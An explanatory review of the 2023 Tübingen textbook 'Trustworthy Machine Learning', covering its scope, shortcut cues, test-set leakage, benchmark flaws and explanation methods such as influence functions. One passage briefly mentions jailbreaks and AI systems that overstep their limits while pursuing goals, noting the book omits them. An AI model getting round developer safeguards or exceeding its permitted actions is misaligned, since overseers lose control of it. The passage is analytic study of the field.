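# The Trustworthy Machine Learning course and textbook of Seong Joon Oh and colleagues

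## The first course and the book's definition of trustworthy machine learning

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is a 373-page textbook by Bálint Mucsányi, Michael Kirchhof, Elisa Nguyen, Alexander Rubinstein and Seong Joon Oh. It is about how to tell whether people can rely on a machine-learning system, and how to build systems they can rely on. The book grew out of a course of the same name that Oh first taught at the University of Tübingen, in Germany, in the winter semester of 2022/23. The authors posted it online on 12 October 2023, four days before the second year's lectures began.

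Oh held a W2 professorship, the middle of Germany's three professorial grades, at Tübingen for four years. He is now an associate professor at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, according to his profile page, *Seong Joon Oh*. He was the lecturer when the course opened on 21 October 2022, and Kirchhof, Nguyen and Rubinstein were three of its four tutors, according to the University of Tübingen's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) page. Mucsányi, for whom the book gives a student email address, was not a tutor. On the following year's page, the University of Tübingen's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Oh's group announces that the course materials have become a book and thanks Mucsányi "for the majority of the work".

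### Models, data and cues

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To build a program that recognizes cars, an engineer collects pictures (the inputs, written X) and attaches the right answer to each (the label, written Y). These pairs are the training data. A training program then adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs closely match the labels. The model's rule for recognizing cars comes from this process instead of being written by an engineer, and it may be one that no engineer would have chosen.

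Any dataset is drawn from a distribution, which determines which inputs and labels occur together and how often. This distribution is written P(X,Y), and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular input. Distributions change, and Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts loungewear sales. It might have worked well until the Covid lockdowns, when people bought far more loungewear than the earlier data would have suggested. New examples from the same distribution as the training data are "in-distribution", and those from a different one are "out-of-distribution", or OOD. A model generalizes well if the rules it learned in training hold in the new situations its users care about.

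A cue is a factor of variation in the data, such as colour, shape or size, and it is there whether or not a model uses it. People decide which cue matters. The same pictures of coloured shapes could be used to train a colour classifier or a shape classifier, and the authors insist that people, not the data, define the task.

### Is scale enough?

Chapter 1 starts from the view that bigger models and more data will solve every problem. There is evidence for this view. The error of language models falls along a power law, y = a·x^b, as the model, its training data or the computing power grows. Because b is negative, every tenfold increase multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^b, as long as the other two do not become a bottleneck. Image classification has improved similarly. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images, the best accuracy rose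 steadily from 2013 to 2020 and then levelled off. The authors looked at the leaderboard on 5 March 2023 and remarked that the field had seemingly "solved ImageNet".

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the work is not finished. They first give economic evidence, writing that not every business used machine learning and that it had not brought "a quantum leap in productivity". They attribute this to three limits.

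The first limit is that machine learning often does not work. Models generalize when they have enough data, suitable built-in assumptions and test conditions that match the training distribution. When the conditions change, performance usually gets much worse. The second limit, cost, follows from the first, because a company whose model keeps failing has to keep repairing it. Repairs require an engineer at about $100,000 a year, new data and computing power. Chapter 2 estimates about €25,000 a year for a single high-end graphics processor and its electricity, and up to $1 million to have a million images labelled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The book presents these figures as rough, but costs like these are a reason a small firm might have avoided machine learning.

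The third limit is trust, which they illustrate with three situations:

- Ten AI doctors diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Most patients would want someone to point out the cancer on the scan before they agreed. This is a problem of explainability.
- A self-driving car follows a winding road along a cliff. The passenger should probably keep hold of the wheel, and the car ought to detect that the surroundings are unusual and warn its driver. This is a problem of uncertainty.
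- DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, produces striking pictures with absurd flaws in them, because its quality holds up only for a restricted set of prompts. This is a problem of OOD generalization.

The cancer case is the best of the three. Ten models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and counting their votes will not expose it. The DALL-E case is a weaker example of a trust problem. It illustrates the first limit, a model that fails on unfamiliar inputs, and a viewer can often see the flaw without any special method. None of the three cases covers evaluation, the book's fourth topic.

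The economic premise makes two claims, one about adoption and one about productivity, which need different evidence. A survey of how many firms use machine learning in their operations could test the first. The second needs a measure such as output per hour worked, which may not change until years after a firm adopts a tool. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives no figures for either claim. The first would stay true at almost any level of adoption because its standard is "every business", and the second doesn't specify how large a gain counts as a "quantum leap". Both claims describe early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and would need new figures to describe 2026.

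These observations also give weak support to the three limits because adoption and productivity are poor measures of trustworthiness. The cost argument applies to companies that train and maintain their own models. A company that pays by the query for a general-purpose language model needs no labelled dataset and perhaps no machine-learning engineer, so adoption could rise a great deal while models stayed as fragile and opaque as before. Productivity could also stay flat with excellent models if firms were slow to reorganize their work around them. The technical limits do not depend on how many companies had adopted machine learning by March 2023. They need technical evidence, which the later chapters supply.

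### "What" and "How"

The book's unifying idea is a distinction between two parts of a machine-learning problem. The "What" part is the relation between input and label, such as a picture and its correct category. The "How" part is the cues the system uses and the reasoning that leads from them to its prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues hold that the "How" part matters more for a robust system, and they see the whole field moving from "What" to "How".

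Their example is a program that recognizes cars. It could rely on the car's body or on the highway in the background. They call the body a causal, robust cue because it makes the label correct and remains when the scenery changes. The highway is a spurious cue because it tends to appear with the label in the training data but does not cause it.

Suppose the training set has 100 pictures, 50 of cars on highways and 50 of other things without a highway. A rule that outputs "car" whenever there is a highway labels all 100 correctly, and so does a rule that responds to car bodies. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it gives no reason to prefer the second rule. But the highway rule would mislabel both an empty highway and a car parked on a lawn. Testing it on new pictures from the original distribution would not reveal this problem, because it would label those correctly too.

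Oh and colleagues turn the distinction into two definitions. In Machine Learning 1.0, a system learns P(X,Y), or something that follows from it such as P(Y|X), from pairs of inputs and labels. In Machine Learning 2.0, it learns P(X,Z,Y) from the same pairs, where Z stands for the cues, explanations or reasoning. Summing P(X,Z,Y) over all values of Z gives P(X,Y). Recovering P(X,Z,Y) from P(X,Y) is harder, because many different distributions over the three variables give the same P(X,Y), and the authors doubt that ordinary data can settle which of them is right.

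The symbol Z has two meanings in these definitions. The book defines a cue as a property of the data, such as the presence of a highway in a picture. But the "How" part is about whether the model's prediction depends on the highway. A system could learn P(Z|X) perfectly, marking car body and highway in every picture, while its label still depended on the highway alone. The book treats correct prediction of Z as a way of making sure that the model chooses the right cue, but that does not follow without a further test of what the label depends on.

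The same caution applies to their example from language. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows a language model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. The model then writes out its reasoning for the next problem and more often gets it right. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to rely on the right cues. But the written reasoning is also output, and we need separate evidence that it describes how the model reached its answer.

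### What the book covers and what it leaves out

OOD generalization, explainability and uncertainty each have a chapter of a little over 100 pages. Evaluation, the fourth topic, shares a 19-page chapter with scalability and the authors' plans for future research, although the three long chapters also cover measurement.

The book leaves out five topics that it describes at the outset as "core parts" of the field. They are fairness; privacy and security; the abuse of AI tools, for instance to make deepfakes or spread falsehoods; the environmental impact of computing; and governance. Lack of expertise cannot be the whole reason, since Oh wrote his doctoral thesis on the privacy and security implications of machine learning. Chapter 2 does have nearly 30 pages on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model gets it wrong, and many people would class that as security.

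Oddly, no chapter of the book covers fairness, although Mucsányi and colleagues write in the preface that one reason for the field is that some models use sensitive features in ways that could treat demographic groups unfairly. That sentence comes almost word for word from the 2022 course description, but the abstract posted with the book leaves out the clause about unfair treatment. The clause looks like a leftover from an earlier, broader plan, though the authors do not explain it.

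The book's framework could have covered part of fairness, but not all of it. If a hiring model bases its decisions on an applicant's sex, the problem is the cue it uses, so the "How" question applies directly. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes demographic disparity, a central concern of fairness research, as a difference between groups in the proportions of acceptances and rejections. A model can use only cues that everyone considers relevant and still accept one group far more often than another. Whether that is unfair depends on a judgment about the outcome, which cannot be made by inspecting the cues.

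The book also does not cover models that act against their instructions, and neither its table of contents nor its list of definitions has an entry for them. The list does include "Devil" and "adversarial goal", but these terms concern attacks by a hostile party outside the model. The closest passage is in the last chapter, where Mucsányi and colleagues describe how OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT with human demonstrations and rankings to teach it "how to behave". They also mention inappropriate outputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer meant to prevent. In a jailbreak, it is the user who defies the rules. A system that oversteps its limits while taking a series of actions towards a goal is a different kind of problem from a picture with the wrong label. The definition of "How" might stretch to cover it, but Mucsányi and colleagues did not write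 it with that in mind.

### A narrow scope or a broad one

Official definitions are much wider. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does what its makers intended and keeps doing it. The other six are safety, security against attacks and mishaps, openness with someone answerable for the results, explanations that people can understand, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. Safety includes the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that deviates from its intended function. The book's definition, from the same year, does not cover systems that misbehave in this way.

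Other university courses choose different topics. Dziedzic and Boenisch (2026) teach a course also called Trustworthy Machine Learning at CISPA, an information security research centre in Saarbrücken. Their students begin with privacy and must work out which data points from a list were used to train a given model. The course then covers model theft and the origin of data. Its listed topics do not include uncertainty, the subject of the book's longest chapter. The University of Oldenburg's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* module is closer to the Tübingen course in its choice of topics, but adds fairness and privacy. Its organizers note that no single textbook covers everything they teach.

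| Subject | The book | NIST | Dziedzic and Boenisch | University of Oldenburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in new conditions | Chapter | Part of validity and reliability | Part of robustness | Yes |
| Explainability | Chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Chapter | No separate characteristic | Not listed | Yes |
| Fairness | Left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
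| Security | Attacks on inputs only | Yes | Yes, including model theft | Attacks on inputs only |
| Governance or accountability | Left out | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

There is a good case for the narrow choice. The book's topics all concern what a prediction is based on and how far it will hold, and they share much of their mathematics. A student can learn the methods, implement them and check the results. Eric Wong, who teaches the subject at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly describes the field as a response to the difficulty of discerning when and how models fail. Covering more topics also takes more teaching time. Dziedzic and Boenisch planned a fourth assignment on fairness, but the one they released in June 2026 was about forging watermarks. In July they removed memorization, security and governance from the final exam because students would have had only a week to prepare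 for them.

Broad definitions are also more exposed to politics than a definition of OOD generalization, which does not change with the administration. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from NIST's framework, according to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and a revision is in progress. Those subjects are close to three of the five that the book leaves out.

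The argument for covering many aspects of trustworthiness is that they interfere with each other. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Interpretability can conflict with privacy. Techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. Boenisch (2025) gives a related reason for including security and governance in the Saarbrücken course, which is that machine-learning applications usually sit inside larger systems, in societies with their own norms and values.

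The narrow scope is the better choice for a technical textbook, as long as nobody takes it for a definition of trustworthiness as a whole. The authors don't, since they call the missing topics core parts of the field. But omitting those topics also leaves a gap in the chapters they did write. For example, one kind of explanation in the book traces a model's output back to the training examples that contributed most to it. In a hospital, those examples are patients' records, so an explanation meant to reassure one patient could reveal another patient's information. A developer deciding whether to show it would need guidance on privacy, and the book has no chapter on that.

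## Generalization and evaluation: what ordinary training data cannot tell a model

A car classifier that responds to highways instead of cars can pass every test drawn from the same distribution as its training pictures. Mucsányi and colleagues center the second chapter of their book on the general form of this problem. When two cues always occur together in the training data, no algorithm can tell from those data alone which cue people care about. Somebody has to supply that information, and the authors complain that it often enters published research unnoticed.

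### Three ways the conditions can change

The book's running example is a system that recognizes the people in an office. If the system meets the same colleagues in new poses, it needs only in-distribution generalization. The authors distinguish three harder cases:

- In cross-domain generalization, colleague A turns up in a party costume, which the system has never seen.
- In cross-bias generalization, A wears B's jacket. The system knows the person and the jacket but has never seen them together, and if it learned to go by clothing it will probably answer "B".
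- In adversarial generalization, A tries to defeat the system, perhaps with a mask of someone else's face. A may have a good reason, such as avoiding surveillance.

Most of the argument concerns the jacket case. Every cue is familiar and only the combination is new, so a wrong answer suggests that the model relied on the wrong cue.

### A dataset with two right answers

Three shapes and three colours make nine combinations. Suppose the training set contains only three of them: red circles labelled 0, green triangles labelled 1 and blue squares labelled 2. These lie along the diagonal of a grid of shapes against colours, so the book calls this a diagonal dataset.

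A classifier that looks only at colour labels every training picture correctly. So does one that looks only at shape. Now suppose the user wanted shape, and tests the colour classifier on one picture of each combination:

| Shape (correct label) | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (0) | 0, right | 1, wrong | 2, wrong |
| Triangle (1) | 0, wrong | 1, right | 2, wrong |
| Square (2) | 0, wrong | 1, wrong | 2, right |

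The classifier gets 3 of 9 right. A user who wanted colour would have marked the same outputs 9 of 9, but would have supplied exactly the same training set. Adding a million more red circles would not show which cue the user wanted. A better algorithm would not help either, because whichever cue it picked, one of the two users would get 3 of 9. Mucsányi and colleagues write that conference papers often report solving this problem, usually with the help of a hidden ingredient.

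One off-diagonal example, a red triangle with the label 1, is enough to rule out colour but does not establish shape. If all the triangles happen to be small, size could also explain the labels until a large triangle or a small circle appears.

Training on such examples takes more care than the logic suggests. With 900 diagonal pictures and 9 off-diagonal ones, the colour rule is still right 99% of the time, and ordinary training minimizes the average error. The simplest fix is to give the rare pictures more weight. The book also derives a method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which sorts the examples into groups g, such as the colour-shape combinations, and looks for the parameters θ that minimize the loss of the worst group:

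min_θ max_g E_(x,y)∼P_g [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and P_g is the distribution of group g. The colour rule gets every off-diagonal group wrong, so it does badly by this measure no matter how rare those groups are.

Both remedies depend on knowing which examples are off-diagonal, which is much harder with photographs. The authors imagine a cat detector and a dataset in which cats, dogs and people usually appear together. Giving extra weight to an unusual picture, such as one of a cat and a dog without a person, would help a model that relies on people to detect cats but make a model that relies on dogs worse.

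### Which cue a network picks

When several cues fit the training data equally well, networks tend to learn the easiest one. The book calls this shortcut bias, or simplicity bias. Its main evidence comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, in which Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of neural network on diagonal datasets of simple drawn shapes, where colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on all combinations of the cues and scored the outputs against each cue in turn. They also generalized the 3-of-9 result by proving that if each cue has L values, a model that follows one cue perfectly scores exactly 1/L on every other cue.

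All three kinds of network relied mainly on colour, and ten runs from different starting parameters gave similar results. Only ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, showed the full order of colour, scale, shape, orientation. The other two followed colour so closely that the remaining cues all scored 33.3% and could not be ranked. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale took its place, which gives the order some further support. Mucsányi and colleagues overstate the finding when they report that the full order holds "regardless of the network architecture and the training algorithm".

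To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured the complexity of each cue. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It cannot be computed in general, so as a substitute they trained ResNet20 networks of different widths to label the pictures by a single cue, and looked for the smallest network whose training error fell below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, 273,000 were not enough. According to earlier theory, the chance that randomly chosen parameters produce a given function shrinks exponentially as the function's complexity grows. Networks that follow simple cues should therefore be far more common among the networks that fit the data.

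This explains the contrast between colour and orientation well, but the middle of the order less well. The researchers estimated how large a region of parameter space leads to each cue by perturbing a trained network's parameters and retraining it, and shape came ahead of scale. Four cues in one set of drawings are also a small sample from which to infer a general law.

Simplicity bias is often useful, because simple rules tend to work on new data from the same distribution. It does harm when the easiest cue is one that people don't want the model to use. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age.

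### Development as a closed system

If the data can't determine which cue a model should use, the developer's other knowledge matters a great deal. Mucsányi and colleagues compare developing a model to a closed thermodynamic system. The system contains a dataset, its annotations, the assumptions built into the model and the engineers' knowledge. Engineers can use these well or badly, but they can't improve the best achievable performance without adding something from outside.

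Information leakage occurs when information meant only for deployment becomes available during development. Suppose a team trains a model on photographs, cartoons and sketches, and wants it to work on paintings, which are not in the training data. The team leaks information if it tunes the model's settings on labelled paintings, even looks at some paintings before choosing the settings, trains on unlabelled paintings, or adopts the method with the best published score on paintings.

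That last example leads to a dilemma. Researchers must test on an unseen domain to find out whether a model generalizes to it, but after the test the domain is no longer unseen. As the authors put it, "as soon as we measure generalizability, we cannot talk about generalization anymore". This claim is too strong for a single test. If a team finishes a model and then tests it once on paintings, the score is a fair estimate for that model. The problem arises when someone uses the score to choose the next model, which is what public benchmarks are for.

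The book's case study is *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. The paper used PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these domains and test it on the fourth. The paper compared ways of switching off some of a network's features during training. Average accuracy on the held-out domains was 79.94% for the baseline, 81.05% with random features switched off, and 82.03% and 82.91% for two strategies that chose features more selectively. The paper then adopted the best strategy, so results on the test domains influenced the design of the method.

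The leak makes the size of the gain doubtful, though the gain may still be real. Choosing the best of four options inflates a score only to the extent that the options differ by chance, and the table has no error bars to indicate how large those differences might be. Most of the gain also came from sketches, where accuracy rose by about 7 points, while accuracy on photos fell slightly. A developer would therefore learn little from the average about accuracy on a fifth kind of picture.

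Mucsányi and colleagues offer remedies that slow the leak of information from the test set but don't stop it. They recommend that developers choose settings using only the training domains and use the test set about once per paper. Benchmark organizers can replace the test data from time to time and compare results with statistical tests, as medical researchers do when two drug trials enrol different patients. Organizers can also add random noise to the reported scores or publish only a ranking.

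Oh and colleagues also concede that leakage sometimes doesn't matter to users. A face-recognition system trained on everyone in the world would never have to generalize to a new person, but people would still be glad that it worked.

### When benchmarks mislead

The last chapter lists nine papers, published between 2014 and 2020, that exposed poor evaluation in different fields. In one of them, Lewis and colleagues found that across three popular question-answering datasets, 58% to 72% of the test answers also appeared among the training answers, and 28% to 34% of the test questions overlapped with training questions.

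Overlap in questions is a more serious problem than overlap in answers, since the same name or date can correctly answer many different questions. On one of the datasets, the large language model T5 answered 36.6% of the test questions correctly. It scored 77.2% where the question overlapped with the training set and 9.4% where neither the question nor the answer did. A program that simply returned the answer to the most similar training question scored zero on the questions without overlap, but still reached a respectable 26.7% overall.

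These percentages come from a 2020 study of three datasets and do not carry over to other tests. In their book, Oh and colleagues already doubted that anyone could be certain a task was new to a model trained on enormous collections of text.

A second failure concerns methods designed to cope with new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare eight such methods with plain training, which minimizes the average error over the pooled data from all training domains. They used seven datasets and three ways of choosing each method's settings. One method was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain. The table gives accuracy in percent, with separate columns for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes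 between domains.

| Data for choosing the settings | Plain training, average | Eight rivals, averages | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5–67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 61.1–64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.2–69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Mucsányi and colleagues reprint only the bottom row of results, as evidence that simple methods do as well as complicated ones when researchers tune them fairly. That row is the one in which information leaks from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 attempts on that domain and still wrote that they do not consider this a valid way to benchmark. The book's conclusion holds anyway, because no rival method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three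 procedures.

The Colored MNIST results show the problem with leakage more clearly than the averages do. IRM beat plain training by almost 12 points when settings were chosen on the test domain, by only about 2 points when they were chosen by holding out each training domain in turn, and not at all when they were chosen on spare images from the training domains. Most of IRM's lead therefore depended on information that a developer facing a new domain would not have.

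Oh co-wrote another of the nine papers, on locating objects in images when the training labels only name them. Later methods had generally reported better results than the simplest one, from 2016, but in a fair comparison that the book reprints, the 2016 method averaged 61.2 and the five later ones averaged between 59.2 and 60.9.

### Collecting "How" data

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that better algorithms will not be enough, and that researchers should collect data about the "How" part of a problem. The two kinds they describe are interventional data, which break up a misleading combination of cues, and additional supervision, which records more about what the annotators know.

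In the book's example of interventional data, most photographs of trains also show rails, so a model can learn to recognize rails instead. To correct this, researchers run a classifier over a large collection of other images and keep those it scores highly for "train". People then remove the images that do contain trains, which takes only a yes or no for each. Many of the remaining images show rails without a train. The book reports the benefit for image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to each object and is scored on how far the marked area overlaps the true one. On a dataset with 20 classes, adding one such image per class (20 in total) improved the overlap by 2%, while adding a hundred per class (2,000 in total) improved it by only 3%.

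One proposed source of additional supervision is information that annotation projects usually throw away. When people click on the pictures that contain a given object, software can record the path of the mouse, the position of the click and the time taken. If the object is a train, for example, a click on it hints at which part of the picture matters. These records are noisy, but they cost almost nothing extra to collect.

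Oh and colleagues also count the human demonstrations and rankings behind ChatGPT as "How" information. By the book's definitions, however, a ranking is closer to "What" data, because it records which output people preferred, and two models could produce that output for different reasons.

The proposal also conflicts with the definition of ML 2.0, in which a system learns about cues from ordinary pairs of inputs and labels. In the last chapter, the authors ask whether this can work and answer "likely no". But a picture of empty rails labeled "no train" is also an ordinary pair, and it helps by changing which combinations occur, without a separate record of the cue. Mouse tracks do add such a record. The book calls both "How" data, although they work differently and one could succeed where the other fails.

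Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, now puts a different idea first on its website. The idea is to store knowledge in external modules that people can read and edit, while the model does the reasoning. But two of the group's recent papers are directly relevant to the book's proposal.

### Later tests with new combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch on grids of cues like the one above. Even after they quadrupled the number of training pictures in a three-by-three diagonal dataset, accuracy fell by 60–80% on unseen combinations. This follows from the book's argument, since extra pictures on the diagonal carry no information about the other cells.

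Every training picture in this experiment had labels for both cues, so the networks had more than the ordinary pairs that the book considers inadequate, but they still failed. If every red thing is a circle, "red" and "circle" label the same pictures, so labelling the cue doesn't help unless some pictures show one cue without the other.

New combinations did help. When the training set covered more than about three-quarters of the grid, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% for most of the datasets. This favours collecting pictures of rails without trains over adding labels to pictures of trains on rails. The researchers did not test mouse tracks, which can separate the train from the rails within a single picture, so the result does not count against them. It does suggest that covering enough of the grid could require much more data as cues are added, because two cues with ten values each make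 100 combinations and six such cues make a million.

Uselis and colleagues openly report using the test set to select the best version of each network, which is leakage by the book's definition. This gave the networks an advantage, so it cannot explain why they failed, though it may have inflated their successful results.

Far fewer combinations could be enough if a network represented its cues separately. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector. Suppose the vector for a red square is the sum of one vector for "red" and one for "square", and so on for every other combination. Then adding the vectors for a blue square and a red circle and subtracting the vector for a red square gives the vector for a blue circle, even if the network has never seen one. The 2025 paper proves that two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization, given this additive structure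 and enough independence between the vectors.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a result in the other direction, for cues with two values each and a linear classifier trained by the standard method on a fixed representation. If the classifier is to handle every combination, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it is trained on, the representation must be additive and the directions for different cues must be at right angles.

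One permitted kind of training set contains only a starting example and, for each cue, one more example that differs from the first in that cue alone. For ten cues, that makes 11 examples out of 1,024 possible combinations. A picture of rails without a train is close to such an example, so the theorem gives the book's proposal some support that it lacked in 2023.

Existing models only partly meet the condition. The researchers tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of widely used image models, and measured how much of the variation in their vectors an additive structure explains. Scores ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline and 1 for a perfect fit. Models with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations, but this correlation does not show that making a model more additive would improve it.

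The theorem also covers only retraining the classifier on a fixed representation, so it does not show how to obtain a suitable representation. A few well-chosen pictures may be enough to change which cue a network uses if it already represents the cues separately. In the 2025 experiments, however, the networks trained from scratch developed a strongly additive structure only after seeing most of the combinations.

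## Explainability and uncertainty: how a model can account for its answers and its doubts

A developer who cannot collect every combination of cues can still try to find out which cue a trained model uses. Mucsányi and colleagues open their third chapter by comparing two ways to prepare a model for new situations. The developer can keep adding tests and retraining the model on whatever it fails, possibly without end, or can find the cue first and then train the model to use a better one. They prefer the second way because it is more scalable, but it works only if the explanation identifies the cue the model actually uses.

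### Features, parameters and training examples

The book defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. An explanation by attribution identifies what contributed most to a model's prediction for a given input. The book distinguishes explanations from justifications, which give reasons why a decision is good but may not describe how the system reached it.

They write a prediction as Y = Model(X; θ(X^tr)), where X is the input, θ the parameters and X^tr the training data. So if a bank's model refuses a loan, the reason could lie in an entry on the application form, the model's parameters, or the past applicants it learned from.

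Parameters are the least promising of these, because a single one means nothing to a person. Researchers instead search for an image that activates some part of the network as strongly as possible. These images can be striking, but many are uninterpretable. Mucsányi and colleagues cite evidence that people learn no more from them than from ordinary data.

### Explanations as straight-line approximations

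People can easily follow a short sum in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The book argues that explanation methods all rely on this in some way, by replacing part of a complicated function with a linear one. The simplest case is the input gradient, which uses the fact that a smooth function f is nearly straight close to any input x:

f(y) ≈ f(x) + (y − x)·∇f(x)

Suppose a car classifier reduces each picture to two numbers between 0 and 1, b for how much car body is visible and h for how much highway. Its score for "car" is f = b + 3h². When both are 1, the score is 4 and the gradient is (1, 6), so a small change in h affects the score six times as much as the same change in b. If h falls by 0.1, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.6, and the true drop is 0.57. But if h falls to 0, the gradient predicts a score of −2, and the true score is 1.

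A method called Integrated Gradients handles large changes by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank picture, to the input. In this example the averages are 1 for the car and 3 for the highway, which add up to the full score of 4. But the result depends on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral for every task.

Mucsányi and colleagues present the link to linear models as a pattern they have noticed. They have not proved that every reasonable method must work this way, and they suggest looking for a proof as a research project. The pattern explains why they expect a permanent trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A substitute simple enough for a person to follow will differ from the network somewhere, and the network itself is perfectly accurate but explains nothing.

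### Testing an explanation without an answer key

The book calls an explanation sound if it identifies the true causes of a prediction. Those causes aren't known in advance, or the explanation would be unnecessary, so researchers have often judged explanations by eye or by whether the area highlighted in a heat map matches the labelled object. If a classifier recognises cars by the highway around them, a heat map that highlights the car does better on the matching test than one that correctly highlights the road.

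One better test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation still outlined the bird in the picture after all the learned parameters had been replaced, so its maps came mostly from edges in the image. Maps made from plain gradients changed markedly. This test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes could still highlight the wrong things.

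In another test, researchers planted a cue by writing captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and they controlled how often the captions were right. A network trained with captions that were always right should rely heavily on them, so a sound attribution map should highlight the text.

The most popular test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast accuracy falls. But deleting pixels also adds information to the image. When researchers blanked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the result looked like a grid of blank squares, and one network classified it as a crossword puzzle.

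### Soundness and usefulness

Even a sound explanation may not help anyone. The book's main evidence is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study in which people studied a model's predictions on some pictures, with or without explanations. On two of the three tasks, they then had to predict the model's output on new pictures. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by that of people who had not, so accuracies of 75% with explanations and 60% without would give a score of 1.25.

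Explanations helped people notice when a model was telling huskies from wolves by the background. They also helped people learn to classify leaves themselves. On the third task, predicting a model's mistakes on ImageNet photographs, no method beat the baseline. Methods that did better on soundness tests were generally no more useful, and on the first two tasks they tended to be less useful. With so few methods and tasks, this negative trend could be due to chance. Still, the results show that soundness scores cannot replace testing explanations on people.

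Another survey in the book asked 26 professionals what they wanted from explanations. Twenty-four wanted explanations without having to learn special commands, and 23 wanted to ask follow-up questions. A language model that writes out its reasoning seems to offer both, and the first chapter presents chain-of-thought prompting as a case where the model "also explains its prediction". But by the book's definitions, the written reasoning could be only a justification, because it can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

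### Tracing an answer to the training data

Explanations that point to training examples have a practical advantage, because a developer can relabel or remove a bad example. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to leave it out, retrain the model and see how the loss on a test case changes. Call the training example z_j, the test case z, and the parameters learned with and without z_j θ and θ₋ⱼ. The effect is then

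L(z; θ₋ⱼ) − L(z; θ)

A positive value means that the example was helping. Doing this for a million examples would take a million extra training runs.

Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining. They give z_j a small extra weight ε in the training loss. Each of the n examples normally has weight 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z_j. Calculus then gives the rate at which the best parameters shift as ε moves away from zero, which is −H⁻¹∇L(z_j; θ). Here ∇L is the slope of the loss in every parameter, and H is a matrix describing how the training loss curves. Multiplying by the slope of the test loss, and flipping the sign so that helpful examples score above zero, gives

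IF(z_j, z) = ∇L(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j; θ)

Dividing this by n gives the predicted effect of leaving z_j out. The score is high when the two examples pull the parameters in the same direction, especially one along which the training loss is flat, so the parameters can move easily.

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. This holds for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, where the predicted effects on handwritten digits nearly matched those from real retraining. For a small neural network, the predictions followed the overall trend but captured finer differences poorly. The matrix H also has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so practical methods only approximate it.

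TracIn, the main alternative in the book, follows the training run itself. Whenever an update uses z_j, the method estimates how much that update lowered the loss on z, and it adds up the estimates:

TracIn(z_j, z) = Σ_t (η_t / |B_t|) ∇L(z_j; θ_t)ᵀ ∇L(z; θ_t)

The sum covers the steps t whose batch of examples, B_t, included z_j, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a temperature of θ degrees for every day. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is θ minus the true temperature. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses two days, one at 10° and one at −4°. The test day has a temperature of 8°.

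| Training day | θ before the update | Gradient, training day | Gradient, test day | TracIn estimate | Actual fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0 | −10 | −8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| −4° | 1 | 5 | −7 | −3.5 | −3.625 |

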